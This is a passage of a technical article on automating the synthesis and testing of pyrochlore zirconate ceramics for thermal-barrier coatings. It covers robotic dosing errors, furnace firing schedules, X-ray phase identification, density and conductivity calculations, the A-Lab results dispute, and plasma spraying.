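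Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that recipe 3 formed two phases partly because it used very small amounts of some elements, but an inaccurate dose is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The lanthanum dose would have to be about 2 mL too small, a shortfall of nearly half, to bring the radius ratio down to the fluorite limit of 1.46. Uneven mixing is more plausible, because parts of a sample can differ in composition even when the total amounts are correct.

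An error in the zirconium dose changes the ratio of A atoms to B atoms:

A ÷ B = total rare-earth volume ÷ zirconium volume

If the robot dispenses 10.3 mL of zirconium solution instead of 10, the ratio falls to 10 ÷ 10.3, or 0.97. If it dispenses 9.7 mL, the ratio rises to 1.03. A small surplus of either kind of atom may fit on the other's sites, and a larger surplus may form a separate phase. Both could change the thermal conductivity. The model's five descriptors don't include this ratio, so the software would treat the change as an effect of the intended recipe.

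The concentration of the stock solutions affects the result in the same way. Rare-earth nitrate crystals usually contain water, commonly six molecules for each metal atom. If a batch of neodymium nitrate had lost one of the six, each gram would contain about 4% more neodymium than the label implied. Calibrating the dispenser would not reveal this, but a chemist could find it by firing a measured portion of the solution and weighing the oxide left behind.

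### Reducing and recording the errors

Diluting the solution for a minor ingredient is a simple remedy. If the neodymium solution were ten times weaker, the recipe would need 5 mL of it, and a 50 µL error would be 1% of the dose. However, this would add a bottle to prepare and more water to boil off. The group's proposal to avoid shares below 10% would also help a little, since it would raise the smallest dose in the example to 1 mL, and the same 50 µL error would be 5% of that.

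Another option is to weigh every dose. *Advancing the Pareto front for thin-film materials using a self-driving laboratory* (MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues, 2021) describes Ada, which closely resembles the Nottingham system. One of Ada's robots combines a palladium nitrate solution with organic fuels and later heats the mixture to form a metal film. People prepare the stock solutions, and the robot pipettes them into a vial on a balance. The software uses the balance readings to reduce dosing errors and record those that remain. The robot then mixes the liquid by repeatedly drawing it up and releasing it.

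Recording the errors could help the Nottingham search even where the robot cannot correct them. If a sample received 5.5% neodymium instead of 5%, the software could enter 5.5% in the training data, so that the measured conductivity is matched to the recipe the robot actually made. Better data also make each experiment more useful. In simulations by MacLeod and colleagues, experimental noise made Ada's search algorithm less effective, although the algorithm still outperformed random choice.

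### Could a robot weigh powders instead?

Robots can also dose powders. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Berkeley that weighs powders to within 0.1% on an automated balance. This matches the digital pipette's bias at 10 mL and is better than its result at 1 mL. Weighing also avoids the problem of viscosity and does not depend on the strength of a stock solution, though the powder's purity and water content still matter.

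Powders are harder to move in a controlled way. Some pour freely while others clump, so a setting that works for one may fail for another. The robot in *FLIP* (2025) has a controller trained in a simulation based on measurements of how easily a powder flows. Takahashi and Nakajima (2025), in *SCU-Hand with Integrated Single-Sheet Valve*, describe a funnel-shaped robotic hand that releases powder through a valve. Its software compares the balance reading with a model of the flow and updates the model during dispensing. Dosing was faster and more accurate with this model than with a standard feedback controller.

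Ingredients that make up a small share of the mixture are still hard to measure accurately with either method. If the solutions in the example contained 0.5 moles of metal per litre, they would yield about 1.5 g of ceramic. The same amount of neodymium as oxide powder would weigh 42 mg, and dosing it to within 0.1% would mean stopping within 0.04 mg of the target.

Powders also need more mixing than solutions. Fei and colleagues use milling balls and a centrifugal mixer, while the related system in *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026) mixes powders in ethanol with ten zirconia balls. A solution needs only stirring at this stage, but the liquid route still requires powder handling later. In the group's manual procedure, the first firing produces a powder that the researchers have to mill and press into a pellet.

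Neither liquid nor powder dispensing has a decisive advantage in speed, because heating limits how quickly samples can be made. The Berkeley system takes about 19 minutes to dispense the powders for a sample and 20 minutes to mix them, while each heating cycle takes an average of 21 hours.

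## Heating, cooling and retrieving samples by robot

In its manual procedure, the Nottingham group fires each sample twice, first to turn the mixed solution into a ceramic powder and then to turn the pressed powder into a dense pellet. The university's statement, carried by AZoRobotics, gives no temperatures, firing times or batch sizes for the robots' furnace run, so the manual procedure is the best guide to what the robots would have to do.

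### From solution to powder

As the solution warms, its water boils off and leaves a thick gel of metal salts and citric acid. According to *Review on the Polymeric and Chelate Gel Precursor*, the organic part of such a gel keeps the metals mixed at the atomic scale. It also provides many evenly spread sites where the oxide can start to crystallise, so the crystals stay small.

The gel then burns. The nitrates supply oxygen and the citric acid acts as fuel, so the reaction needs heat only to start it. *Combustion Synthesis of Materials for Application in Supercapacitors* explains that once the mixture reaches its ignition temperature, the reaction releases enough energy to sustain itself. Citrate gels usually ignite between about 200 and 400 °C, depending on the metals and any additives. For lanthanum nitrate and exactly enough citric acid, the ideal reaction is:

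6 La(NO₃)₃ + 5 C₆H₈O₇ → 3 La₂O₃ + 30 CO₂ + 20 H₂O + 9 N₂

This produces 59 molecules of gas for every six lanthanum atoms. A sample that yields 1.5 g of ceramic contains about 0.005 moles of rare earths, so its nitrates and citric acid would release more than 2 litres of gas at 300 °C. The zirconium acetate would add more, because acetate is also a fuel.

The gas blows the gel into a foam. *CaCu3Ti4O12 Perovskite Materials for Advanced Oxidation Processes for Water Treatment* describes the product of such reactions as porous and foamy, and gives a burning time of 30 to 45 seconds. *Synthesis and characterization of nanoceria for electrochemical sensing applications* identifies the proportion of fuel as an important influence on the shape and structure of the particles, so a robot has to dose both the citric acid and the metals consistently.

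Real reactions can release gases that the ideal equation leaves out. *Fabrication of Nanoyttria by Method of Solution Combustion Synthesis* reports nitrogen dioxide, ammonia and hydrogen cyanide in the gases from yttrium nitrate and glycine. Nitrogen dioxide and hydrogen cyanide appeared from about 124 °C, well before the mixture ignited at 238 °C. Nottingham's fuel is citric acid, which, unlike glycine, contains no nitrogen, so ammonia and cyanide may be less of a concern there. Nitrogen oxides are still likely because they can come from the nitrates. If all the nitrate in the 1.5 g example left as nitrogen oxides, it would make about a third of a litre of toxic gas at room temperature. A furnace holding eight such samples would need good extraction.

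Burning leaves a fine ash that may still contain carbon, and its atoms may not yet be in their final positions. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore hold the ash at 1,000 °C for two hours, which burns off any remaining fuel and lets the atoms move into a more regular crystal structure.

### From powder to dense pellet

The powder from the first firing is too loose for reliable thermal measurements. In the manual procedure, researchers mill it for an hour with ethanol and 2.5 mm zirconia balls, pausing for five minutes after every ten to prevent overheating. They then press it lightly at 5 megapascals (MPa) in a die 12.7 mm wide, and squeeze it from all sides at 200 MPa, about 2,000 times atmospheric pressure.

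The result is a "green body", a pellet of packed grains that has not yet been through the second firing. It holds together well enough to handle but chips and crumbles easily. At 1,600 °C the grains join by sintering, which doesn't require any part of the pellet to melt. Atoms move towards the points where grains touch, so the contacts widen and the pores between the grains shrink. The group aims for a pellet at least 90% as dense as the material would be without pores.

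The finished pellets are between 10.1 and 10.4 mm in diameter, about a fifth narrower than the die. If a pellet shrank equally in every direction, it would lose nearly half its volume. A robot that handled pellets directly would have to put down a pellet 12.7 mm wide and later pick it up when it was about 10.2 mm wide and less than 2 mm thick. The pellet might also have moved as it shrank.

The university's statement does not mention milling or pressing, so the sample the robots retrieved was probably a powder from a single firing rather than a sintered pellet. The term "processed sample" could mean either. Berkeley's A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic powders, has a similar gap in automation. Its robots grind fired samples, but people still press the powder at about 700 MPa and sinter the pellets for conductivity tests, according to *Combining physical models with dynamically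 acquired experimental information*. The Nottingham laboratory is modular, so its developers could add a pressing unit later.

### How long the two firings take

The manual schedule gives these times, starting and finishing at 25 °C:

| Stage | First firing (1,000 °C) | Second firing (1,600 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | 97.5 minutes at 10 °C per minute | 315 minutes at 5 °C per minute |
| Holding | 120 minutes | 360 minutes |
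| Cooling | 97.5 minutes at 10 °C per minute | 315 minutes at 5 °C per minute |
| **Total** | **About 5.3 hours** | **16.5 hours** |

Together, the firings take nearly 22 hours, including almost 14 hours of heating and cooling. The second firing takes most of the total time because it has a higher peak temperature, a longer hold and slower heating and cooling. Chowdhury and colleagues chose the slow rates after earlier experiments with gadolinium zirconate, which sinters less readily than lanthanum zirconate. Slow cooling gives the atoms more time to settle into the ordered pyrochlore structure.

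The true times are probably longer, because a furnace loses heat more slowly as it approaches room temperature. The controller can slow the cooling by adding heat, but it cannot speed it up without a fan or an open door. Suppose a furnace cooled at 5 °C per minute down to 500 °C, and then at a rate proportional to its difference from room temperature. Cooling from 500 to 100 °C would take 2.9 hours instead of the programmed 1.3.

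Cooling can be slow in the glovebox version of A-Lab that Fei and colleagues describe. Its furnaces heat at 2 °C per minute and hold the peak temperature for 12 hours, so a firing at 400 °C takes about 15 hours before cooling begins. The average cycle takes 21 hours, which leaves roughly 6 hours to cool to 100 °C, or less than 1 °C per minute. This is an estimate, because the 21-hour average covers firings at different temperatures.

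Shorter schedules would save time but might leave reactions unfinished. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) held samples at temperature for only 4 hours in the original A-Lab, described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Many of their successful samples still contained prominent by-products, which they attribute to incomplete reactions. When they reground some failed samples by hand and fired them at higher temperatures, two more of the intended materials formed. The Nottingham samples start as solutions, so their metals have less far to travel, but the pellets still need time to become dense.

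### Why batch size matters more than arm speed

For a furnace that runs around the clock, the daily output is:

Output = 24 × N ÷ (F + T)

N is the number of samples in each run, F is the firing time in hours, and T is the turnaround time, during which robots unload one batch and load the next. The Nottingham group uses separate furnaces for its two firings, so one batch's first firing can overlap with another's second, and the 16.5-hour second firing limits throughput. The table shows the effect of halving an assumed turnaround of one hour.

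| Pellets per run | Pellets per day, 1-hour turnaround | Pellets per day, 30-minute turnaround |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 11.0 | 11.3 |

Doubling the batch size doubles output, whereas doubling the robot's speed raises output by about 3%. Arm speed would limit output only with very large batches. Tohoku University's 2026 robotic system for steel takes about 800 seconds per sample, excluding heat treatment. A 16.5-hour firing takes about 74 times as long, so a furnace on that schedule would have to hold about that many samples to match the system's rate.

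Fei and colleagues' figures also indicate that the furnaces limit output more than the robots do. The robots need about 76 minutes per sample for dispensing, mixing, grinding and preparing it for X-ray measurement. Even if they worked on only one sample at a time, they could process about 19 a day. The two furnaces, each holding six samples, could fire fewer than 14 a day. The laboratory made 352 samples in 53 days, or between six and seven a day. Part-filled furnaces, manual steps and waits for new instructions could all have contributed to this lower output.

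Larger batches require samples to share a temperature schedule. Fei and colleagues rounded each firing temperature to the nearest 50 °C to fit more samples in each batch. Szymanski and colleagues averaged the temperatures suggested for a material's five leading recipes and used the average for all five. The Nottingham group tuned its second firing so that several compositions could sinter at once.

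When recipes share a firing schedule, a promising one can look poor. In Fei and colleagues' search for battery materials, a compound of lithium, manganese, scandium and chlorine had an ionic conductivity (a measure of how easily charged atoms move through it) of only 0.046 millisiemens per centimetre after firing at 450 °C. Its ingredients had probably not reacted fully. A closely related recipe fired at higher temperatures reached 0.144. The same risk applies when searching for materials by thermal conductivity, because incomplete firing can leave extra pores or a second phase.

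The Nottingham software proposed two recipes at a time, and the group planned two pellets of each, so each round would fill only half of an eight-place furnace. In *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information*, the Berkeley team chose recipes in multiples of eight for one stage of its search because each furnace held eight samples. Larger rounds would fill more of the Nottingham furnace, but the software would have to choose more recipes before it had results from the others.

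### Getting a wet sample into a hot furnace

Unlike a person, a robot carrying a crucible of solution along a programmed path doesn't slow down when the liquid sloshes, so its speed and the fill level have to be safe every time. A spill loses material and may damage the furnace's heating elements or contaminate other samples. If the liquid is well mixed, losing some before heating makes the sample smaller without changing its composition. But a splash into a neighbouring crucible changes the composition of that sample, and the software would have no record of it.

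Drying the sample before the transfer removes most of this risk. The original A-Lab pipettes its mixture of powder and ethanol into a crucible and dries it at 80 °C in a closed evaporation system before an arm carries it to the furnace. The same could work for a nitrate solution. *Facile construction of a novel NiFe2O4@P-doped g-C3N4 nanocomposite* describes drying a solution of nitrates and citric acid at 90 °C before heating it to 400 °C. The dried gel would still contain fuel and oxidiser, so the robot would have to keep it away from hot surfaces.

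Chowdhury and colleagues list no separate drying step. At 10 °C per minute, a furnace starting at 25 °C passes 100 °C after about 8 minutes and 400 °C after less than 40. Twenty millilitres of water makes about 34 litres of steam at 100 °C, all of which has to escape before the gel can burn. Slower heating would make the boiling gentler, but it would do little to restrain the combustion, which needs no outside heat once it starts. At the 2 °C per minute that A-Lab uses up to 300 °C, reaching 400 °C would take just over three hours, so the first firing would last about 2.5 hours longer.

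Foam is another problem in a shared furnace. Fei and colleagues put metal caps on their crucibles to reduce evaporation and stop samples from contaminating each other. A tight cap would be dangerous on a burning nitrate gel because the gas has to escape. Deep crucibles, small fills and loose covers could keep the ash inside, but each run would then hold fewer or smaller samples. Alternatively, each gel could be burned in a separate vented container and only the ash put in the furnace.

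The choice of fuel also affects safety. *Review on the Polymeric and Chelate Gel Precursor* reports that mixtures of glycine and nitrates can sometimes react explosively, and that glycine ignites at a lower temperature than citrate. Citric acid is therefore the more cautious choice. Even so, *Recent Advances in Layered Metal‐Oxide Cathodes for Application in Potassium‐Ion Batteries* warns of strong heat release and potentially toxic fumes from combustion methods, including those that use citric acid. A robot can keep people away from the fumes, but then nobody may be nearby to notice a boil-over.

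### Doors, racks and grippers

Robots often find a crucible by going to a stored position. *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a study that used A-Lab to test reactions between pairs of powders, describes an arm that moves samples between machines through precisely programmed points. This works well as long as everything stays in place, which heat makes harder. An alumina tray 20 cm long grows by about 2.5 mm between room temperature and 1,600 °C, then shrinks again as it cools. Repeated firings could gradually shift a loose tray until the gripper misses it or knocks over a crucible.

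The Berkeley robots move crucibles in batches rather than reaching into the furnace for each one. In Fei and colleagues' system, the arm uses a purpose-made steel handle to lift a heating rack of up to six crucibles into the furnace. The handle gives the arm the same shape to grip each time and keeps the arm's fingers away from the hot chamber. Szymanski and colleagues use an alumina tray that holds up to eight crucibles and an arm on a rail that can reach four furnaces. Motors open and close the furnace doors.

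The Nottingham group's manual sintering furnace loads from below. In furnaces of this type, a platform carries the samples up into the heated chamber and lowers them afterwards, so a robot arm could collect them without reaching inside. The platform and its insulation would still be hot, and the robot would need confirmation that the platform was fully lowered. The university does not say whether its robots use this furnace or another one.

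### Knowing when a sample is cool enough

A furnace's temperature sensor measures the chamber, and a thick crucible can remain hotter than the air around it. The robot therefore needs either a separate reading from the sample or a waiting time with a safe margin. The Berkeley systems handle cooling in several ways:

| Source | Heating and holding | Cooling and removal |
|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues | 2 °C per minute to 300 °C, then 15 °C per minute; 4-hour hold | Natural cooling to 100 °C, removal, then a 10-minute wait |
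| Fei and colleagues | 2 °C per minute; 12-hour hold | Natural cooling to 100 °C, then removal |
| *The Precursor Genome* | 2 °C per minute to 300 °C, then 5 °C per minute; 1-hour hold | Natural cooling to room temperature |
| *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* | 2 °C per minute to 300 °C, then 5 °C per minute to 1,100 °C; 12-hour hold | Natural cooling to 300 °C, then the door opens automatically |

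Opening the door at 300 °C speeds up the part of the cycle when a closed furnace cools most slowly. The furnace in the earlier example, which cools at 5 °C per minute at 500 °C, would take about two hours to cool from 300 to 100 °C with its door closed, and opening the door could save much of that time. This should not affect the crystal structure of a zirconate, since the metal atoms barely move at 300 °C. Opening the door at 1,200 °C could affect the structure and damage anything near the furnace.

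Sudden cooling can also crack a ceramic, because the surface shrinks before the inside does. The group's programmed cooling poses little danger to the pellets. At 5 °C per minute, the centre of a pellet 1.4 mm thick with the thermal diffusivity of recipe 1 would be only about 0.03 °C hotter than the surface. A cold steel gripper or a rush of room air cools a surface much faster. Crucibles and trays are more likely to crack than the pellets because they are thicker, and a cracked tray could spill the entire batch.

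The statement describes the cooling at Nottingham as "controlled", which could mean that the sample cools at a programmed rate, that the robot removes it only once it reaches a set temperature, or both. The cooling rate and removal temperature would affect the ceramic as well as safety. If cooling rates varied between runs, two samples made from the same recipe could contain different amounts of pyrochlore and fluorite.

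### Recovering from a fault

A furnace is usually harder to stop safely partway through a task than a liquid dispenser, because at 1,600 °C it stays hot for hours after its power goes off. An arm that stops inside the chamber may be damaged. The safest response depends on when the fault occurs. If the arm fails before loading, the furnace should stay closed and the sample should wait outside. If the arm fails while a batch is firing, the furnace can finish its program and cool with the door shut. This requires a furnace controller that keeps running when the robot's software crashes, and software that does not lose its record of which sample is in which position.

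Sensors could catch many faults before they become serious. A door switch can confirm that the door is fully open, a camera can check the rack's position, and a balance can show whether a crucible lost more mass than the chemistry predicts. Weighing would be especially useful for combustion, where a low reading could mean that foam had carried ash out of the crucible.

Staff still handle some faults at Berkeley's A-Lab, where Szymanski and colleagues report an average exception rate of about 3.9% across stations over 1.5 years. Staff can fix a hardware problem at one station while the others continue. This suits furnaces well, since a batch that is already firing does not need the robot arms. It does not help if the furnace itself fails, because one failed run can ruin eight samples and take most of a day to repeat.

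## Measuring the fired sample, and the steps left before it is a coating

Before the Nottingham group can use a fired pellet to improve the model, it has to find out whether the pellet is a pyrochlore and how well it conducts heat. The best guide to these measurements, as with the firing, is the manual procedure in the November preprint.

### How X-rays tell pyrochlore from fluorite

X-rays reflect weakly from each layer of atoms in a crystal. At most angles the reflections from successive layers cancel out, but at certain angles they reinforce each other and the detector records a peak. Bragg's law gives those angles:

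λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Chowdhury and colleagues use X-rays from a copper source, with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms. Charts show the angle as 2θ, the total change in the beam's direction.

Pyrochlore's repeating unit is a cube about twice as wide as fluorite's, because the ordered pattern of metal atoms and empty oxygen sites repeats over twice the distance. The larger unit produces extra peaks. For a unit 10.7 ångströms wide, a plausible value for these zirconates, two of the extra peaks appear at about 36.6° and 43.9°, where fluorite has none.

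*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that X-ray diffraction can miss ordering when the ordered atoms have similar numbers of electrons, since electrons scatter the X-rays. In zirconates, the extra peaks from ordering are visible, though weak, because a zirconium ion has 36 electrons and the rare-earth ions in the group's recipes have 54 to 67. X-ray diffraction is much less able to show how the rare earths are arranged among themselves.

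A small amount of fluorite in a pyrochlore sample is harder to spot, because every fluorite peak lies close to a strong pyrochlore one. The group therefore compares enlarged views of one strong pyrochlore peak, labelled (622). For a pyrochlore with a repeating unit 10.7 ångströms wide, this peak falls at about 57.0°. A fluorite rich in ytterbium, whose atoms are smaller, might have a unit 5.2 ångströms wide and a matching peak at 58.8°. The instrument takes a reading every 0.02°, so it would easily separate these two peaks. If the fluorite unit were closer to half the width of the pyrochlore unit, the peaks would merge into one lopsided hump.

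The position of the peak also gives the width of the repeating unit, a:

a = λ√44 ÷ (2 sin θ)

The 44 comes from the peak's label (6² + 2² + 2²). The preprint omits the 2 in front of sin θ. The formula as printed would double the width and make the calculated density eight times too low, so the group probably made the mistake only in the text, not in its calculations.

### Finding the density in air and water

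The group weighs each pellet in air and then under water. The pellet seems lighter in water by the weight of the water it displaces, which reveals its volume:

ρ = A ÷ (A − B) × (ρw − ρa) + ρa

A and B are the readings in air and water, and ρw and ρa are the densities of water and air. The first-round pellet of recipe 1 was 10.24 mm wide and 1.39 mm thick, with a density of 6.359 grams per cubic centimetre. It should therefore have weighed about 0.730 g in air and 0.616 g in water.

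The pellet is so small that an air bubble of one cubic millimetre would lower the reading in water by a milligram and the calculated density by almost 1%. Water that soaks into open pores raises the calculated density, because those pores no longer count as part of the volume. Some laboratories correct for this by also weighing the soaked pellet in air, but Chowdhury and colleagues do not describe doing so.

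Porosity, φ, is the share of the pellet's volume that consists of pores:

φ = 1 − measured density ÷ theoretical density

The theoretical density is that of a perfect crystal, calculated from the mass of the atoms in one repeating unit and the unit's volume. Small errors in the unit's width matter because the volume depends on the cube of the width. For recipe 1, a width of 10.54 ångströms would give a porosity of about 5%, and 10.66 ångströms would give less than 2%.

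### Timing a pulse of heat

The laser-flash method measures thermal diffusivity. A short pulse of light heats one face of the pellet while an infrared detector records the temperature of the other face. In the simplest version of the method, which ignores heat lost to the surroundings, the diffusivity is:

α = 0.139 × L² ÷ t½

L is the thickness and t½ is the time the far face takes to reach half its final temperature rise. The recipe 1 pellet had a diffusivity of 0.836 square millimetres per second, so its half-rise time would have been about 0.32 seconds.

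Because the thickness is squared, a 1% error in L causes a 2% error in α. This pellet's thickness varied by 0.4%, which corresponds to 0.9% in the diffusivity. The preprint reports a standard deviation of only 0.2%, which probably covers the variation between repeated flashes on the same pellet but not the uncertainty in its thickness.

### Calculating the conductivity

The conductivity of the pellet, pores included, is:

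k′ = α × c × ρ

Here c is the specific heat, the energy needed to warm one gram by one degree. The group estimates it by adding the heat capacities of the oxides that make up the material, a method called the Neumann–Kopp rule. Chowdhury and colleagues do not give their value for c, so this example assumes typical room-temperature heat capacities of 109 joules per mole per degree for the rare-earth oxides and 56 for zirconia. Recipe 1 contains one unit of rare-earth oxide for every two of zirconia, so the total is 109 + 2 × 56 = 221 joules per mole per degree. One mole of the material weighs 589 g, which gives a specific heat of 0.375 joules per gram per degree.

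The group then corrects for the pores:

k = k′ ÷ (1 − 4φ/3)

With an assumed porosity of 5%, the calculation for recipe 1 is:

- **Pellet as measured:** 0.836 × 10⁻⁶ × 375 × 6,359 = 1.994 W/mK
- **Fully dense material:** 1.994 ÷ 0.933 = 2.14 W/mK

The published value is 2.03 W/mK. A porosity of just over 1% would give that value, and so would a porosity of 5% with a specific heat of 0.356. The porosity column in the preprint's table of pellets is empty, so nobody outside the group can repeat the correction. The uncertainty matters because the 0.11 W/mK difference between 2.14 and 2.03 is almost as large as the difference between recipes 1 and 2.

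### Why the mixed samples have no conductivity value

Chowdhury and colleagues gave no thermal conductivity values for recipes 3 and 4 because their methods for finding specific heat and density do not easily apply to samples with two phases.

A rough estimate of thermal conductivity is still possible. The Neumann–Kopp sum for specific heat depends on which oxides are present, not on how the atoms are arranged, and weighing in water gives the density of any solid. An assumed specific heat of 0.37 gives conductivities between 1.1 and 1.6 W/mK for the five pellets before any correction for pores. That correction is harder because it needs the theoretical density, which depends on the amount of each phase and the size of its repeating unit. If the pellets were 10% porous, the corrected values would be 15% higher.

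However, these numbers would make poor training data. The model's descriptors treat each recipe as a single crystal, but a mixture's conductivity also depends on how much of each phase formed and where. Two pellets of recipe 3 differed in diffusivity by about 40% but in density by only 3.5%. By the group's formula, pores lower conductivity only slightly faster than they lower density, so a 3.5% difference in porosity would change the diffusivity by about 1%. Cracks or different amounts of the two phases are more likely explanations.

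A person who finds two phases in a sample can take that into account when choosing what to try next. The group's software accepts only a conductivity, so a blank result leaves the model unchanged, and the next search could return to the same kind of recipe. Entering an artificially high conductivity would steer the search away, but it would also make the model less accurate about how composition affects heat flow. The loop needs to use the X-ray result itself, so software has to interpret the pattern reliably.

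### How software identifies phases

Researchers usually compare a measured pattern with those of known crystals. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to 1938, when J. D. Hanawalt introduced a method for identifying a substance from its strongest peaks. Computers now compare many more peaks, and some programs use neural networks trained on simulated patterns.

Rietveld refinement is a more demanding check. Software calculates the full diffraction pattern that a proposed set of crystal phases should produce, then adjusts the sizes of their repeating units, the shapes of the peaks and the amount of each phase until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. A good fit supports the proposed set but does not prove it, because a different set may fit equally well.

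The original A-Lab in Berkeley automated both stages. One program proposed the phases, and a second, trained by trial and error, selected which settings to adjust during refinement. Szymanski and colleagues trained the second program on eight patterns from separately made samples of one compound, lithium manganese oxide. In tests on three mixtures of two compounds, it recovered the expected proportions. The laboratory then had to use it on dozens of unfamiliar materials, many with four or more elements.

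### The dispute over the A-Lab's results

In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that their system, A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. They counted an attempt as a success if the intended compound made up more than half of the product by weight.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected on social media to the quality of the X-ray analysis. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then led a full re-examination. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials, and they found problems with 35 of the 36 compounds that they counted as claimed successes:

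| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted ordering of atoms, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the literature | 3 |

Some compounds have more than one problem. The most common problem is that crystal databases built from calculations usually assign each site to one element, but in real materials different elements often share sites at random. The A-Lab's targets included five pyrochlores of lead, antimony and a third metal, in which the antimony and the third metal were arranged regularly. Chemists had reported random versions of all five in the 1980s. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons, so the ordered and random versions of the tin compound give nearly identical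 X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the A-Lab's pattern with the known pyrochlore and some tin oxide, and they argued that anyone claiming a new compound has to rule out such explanations.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory, replied in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he presented more data supporting the compounds and accepted that a person could do a better refinement. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, not what the best human could do with its data.

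*Nature* later published an *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they had meant "new" to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, but X-ray diffraction alone could not settle the other four. They also removed one compound that the training data had included by mistake. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic" materials instead of "novel" ones.

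The critics were largely right about novelty. The two sides still disagree more about identification, although reviewers did assess the team's re-analysis. Part of the disagreement may be about whether a disordered version of a predicted compound counts as that compound.

This problem is less likely to affect the Nottingham group because it wants the rare earths to mix at random, and the difference between pyrochlore and fluorite is usually visible. But partly ordered samples could cause a similar difficulty. If some zirconium and rare-earth atoms swapped places, the extra pyrochlore peaks would weaken without disappearing, and software that recognised only perfect pyrochlore or perfect fluorite could wrongly report a mixture of the two.

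### Better identification since 2025

Fei and colleagues describe Dara, a program that some of the A-Lab's researchers have since built to report uncertainty in its results. Dara starts with known crystals containing the right elements and removes duplicates and those that calculations suggest are very unstable. It then adds one phase at a time and runs a refinement for each promising combination. By default, it stops when another phase improves the fit by less than 2%, or when it reaches five phases. If several combinations fit well, Dara lists them all so that a person can choose between them or run another kind of test.

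For recipe 3, such a program could compare a single pyrochlore, a single fluorite and a mixture of the two. It would have no exact reference for a new five-metal recipe, so it would have to start from a similar crystal and adjust the size of its repeating unit. Dara favours matches that need only small adjustments, which helps prevent false matches but might count against an unusual composition.

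*MatDiffract* (2026) also uses refinement to check its first guesses. Its developers compared it with a widely used commercial program on 875 measured patterns, but these all came from single-phase samples, which are easier to analyse than mixtures.

Disorder still causes mistakes at the prediction stage. Juelsholt (2026) reports in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that MatterGen, Microsoft's tool for proposing new materials, presented as new a compound that was already in its training data. Juelsholt also reports that such tools often misidentify known disordered materials as new ordered ones.

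Imperfect identification can still guide a search. *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (Rendy, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes an A-Lab search for sodium battery materials that learns from impure samples in two ways. It avoids recipes with more of the elements found in the unwanted phases, and it favours recipes whose predicted crystal size matches that of the wanted phase. One early sample with equal parts hafnium, zirconium and germanium was about 53% wanted phase by weight. The software cut the germanium sharply, and the next sample was a single phase. The method also improved purity in some cases where the automated refinement had missed a minor impurity.

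The method would need some adaptation for Nottingham's mixed samples, because the pyrochlore and the fluorite probably contain the same elements in different proportions. The size of each phase's repeating unit would be the more useful clue. If the pyrochlore's unit in recipe 3 were unusually large and the fluorite's unusually small, that would support the idea that lanthanum and ytterbium had separated. The next recipe could then contain less ytterbium, even without a conductivity value for the failed one.

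### From a pellet to something an engineer can spray

A good pellet shows that a composition forms the right crystal and conducts little heat. To test the composition as a coating, the group would have to make more of it in a form that a spray gun can use.

In atmospheric plasma spraying, a carrier gas blows powder into a very hot jet of gas. The particles melt, flatten when they hit the surface, and overlap to build up the coating. The powder must flow steadily, so manufacturers usually gather fine grains into larger granules. Very fine particles clog the feed and are hard to inject into the jet, which is one reason to suspend them in a liquid. A third option is to spray a solution of metal salts that turns into ceramic in flight. That would suit the fellowship's focus on liquid ingredients and would avoid the milling and pressing that pellets need.

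All three routes use far more material than a pellet. A coating 250 micrometres thick on a disc 25 mm across contains about 0.7 g of ceramic, about as much as the recipe 1 pellet, but much of the spray misses the disc or bounces off. If a tenth of the spray stuck, each disc would need about 7 g, and a durability test needs several discs. The robots would have to make larger batches, or people would have to take over once a composition looked promising.

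Spraying can also change the crystal structure. The pellets cool slowly enough for their atoms to become ordered, but a sprayed droplet solidifies in a tiny fraction of a second, which may leave its atoms in the fluorite arrangement. Some metal oxides evaporate more readily than others in the jet, so the coating's composition may differ slightly from that of the feedstock. The group would therefore have to repeat the X-ray measurements on the coating.

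### The group's earlier work on spraying

The 2021 paper *Plasma Spray Process Parameters Configuration using Sample-efficient Batch Bayesian Optimization* lists six settings that affect the coating's thickness, porosity and hardness: the flow rates of two plasma gases and the carrier gas, the current in the gun, the powder feed rate and the distance to the part. Each trial is slow and expensive, so the search for good settings resembles the search for good compositions.

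Several members of the Nottingham group had already applied active learning to this step. In *Active learning-driven uncertainty reduction for in-flight particle characteristics of atmospheric plasma spraying*, Memon, Gjerde and colleagues (2023) sprayed silicon, which engineers use in coatings for ceramic-matrix composites, a possible alternative to metal in future engines. They trained a Gaussian process on 26 spray runs to predict the speed and temperature of the particles in flight, then let the software choose further runs where its predictions were most uncertain.

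Adding six runs chosen by algorithm cut the prediction error by an average of 52.9%, a large improvement for 23% more data. Any six extra runs would probably have reduced the error somewhat, so the 52.9% does not isolate the benefit of choosing them by algorithm. But in the later pyrochlore search, the first two new results made the model's predictions worse.

The earlier study covered a different step and a different material. Its model predicted how the particles behaved before they landed, not how well the coating insulated or how long it lasted. The work gave the group experience that could be useful if a pyrochlore reaches the spraying stage.

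### How porosity changes the comparison

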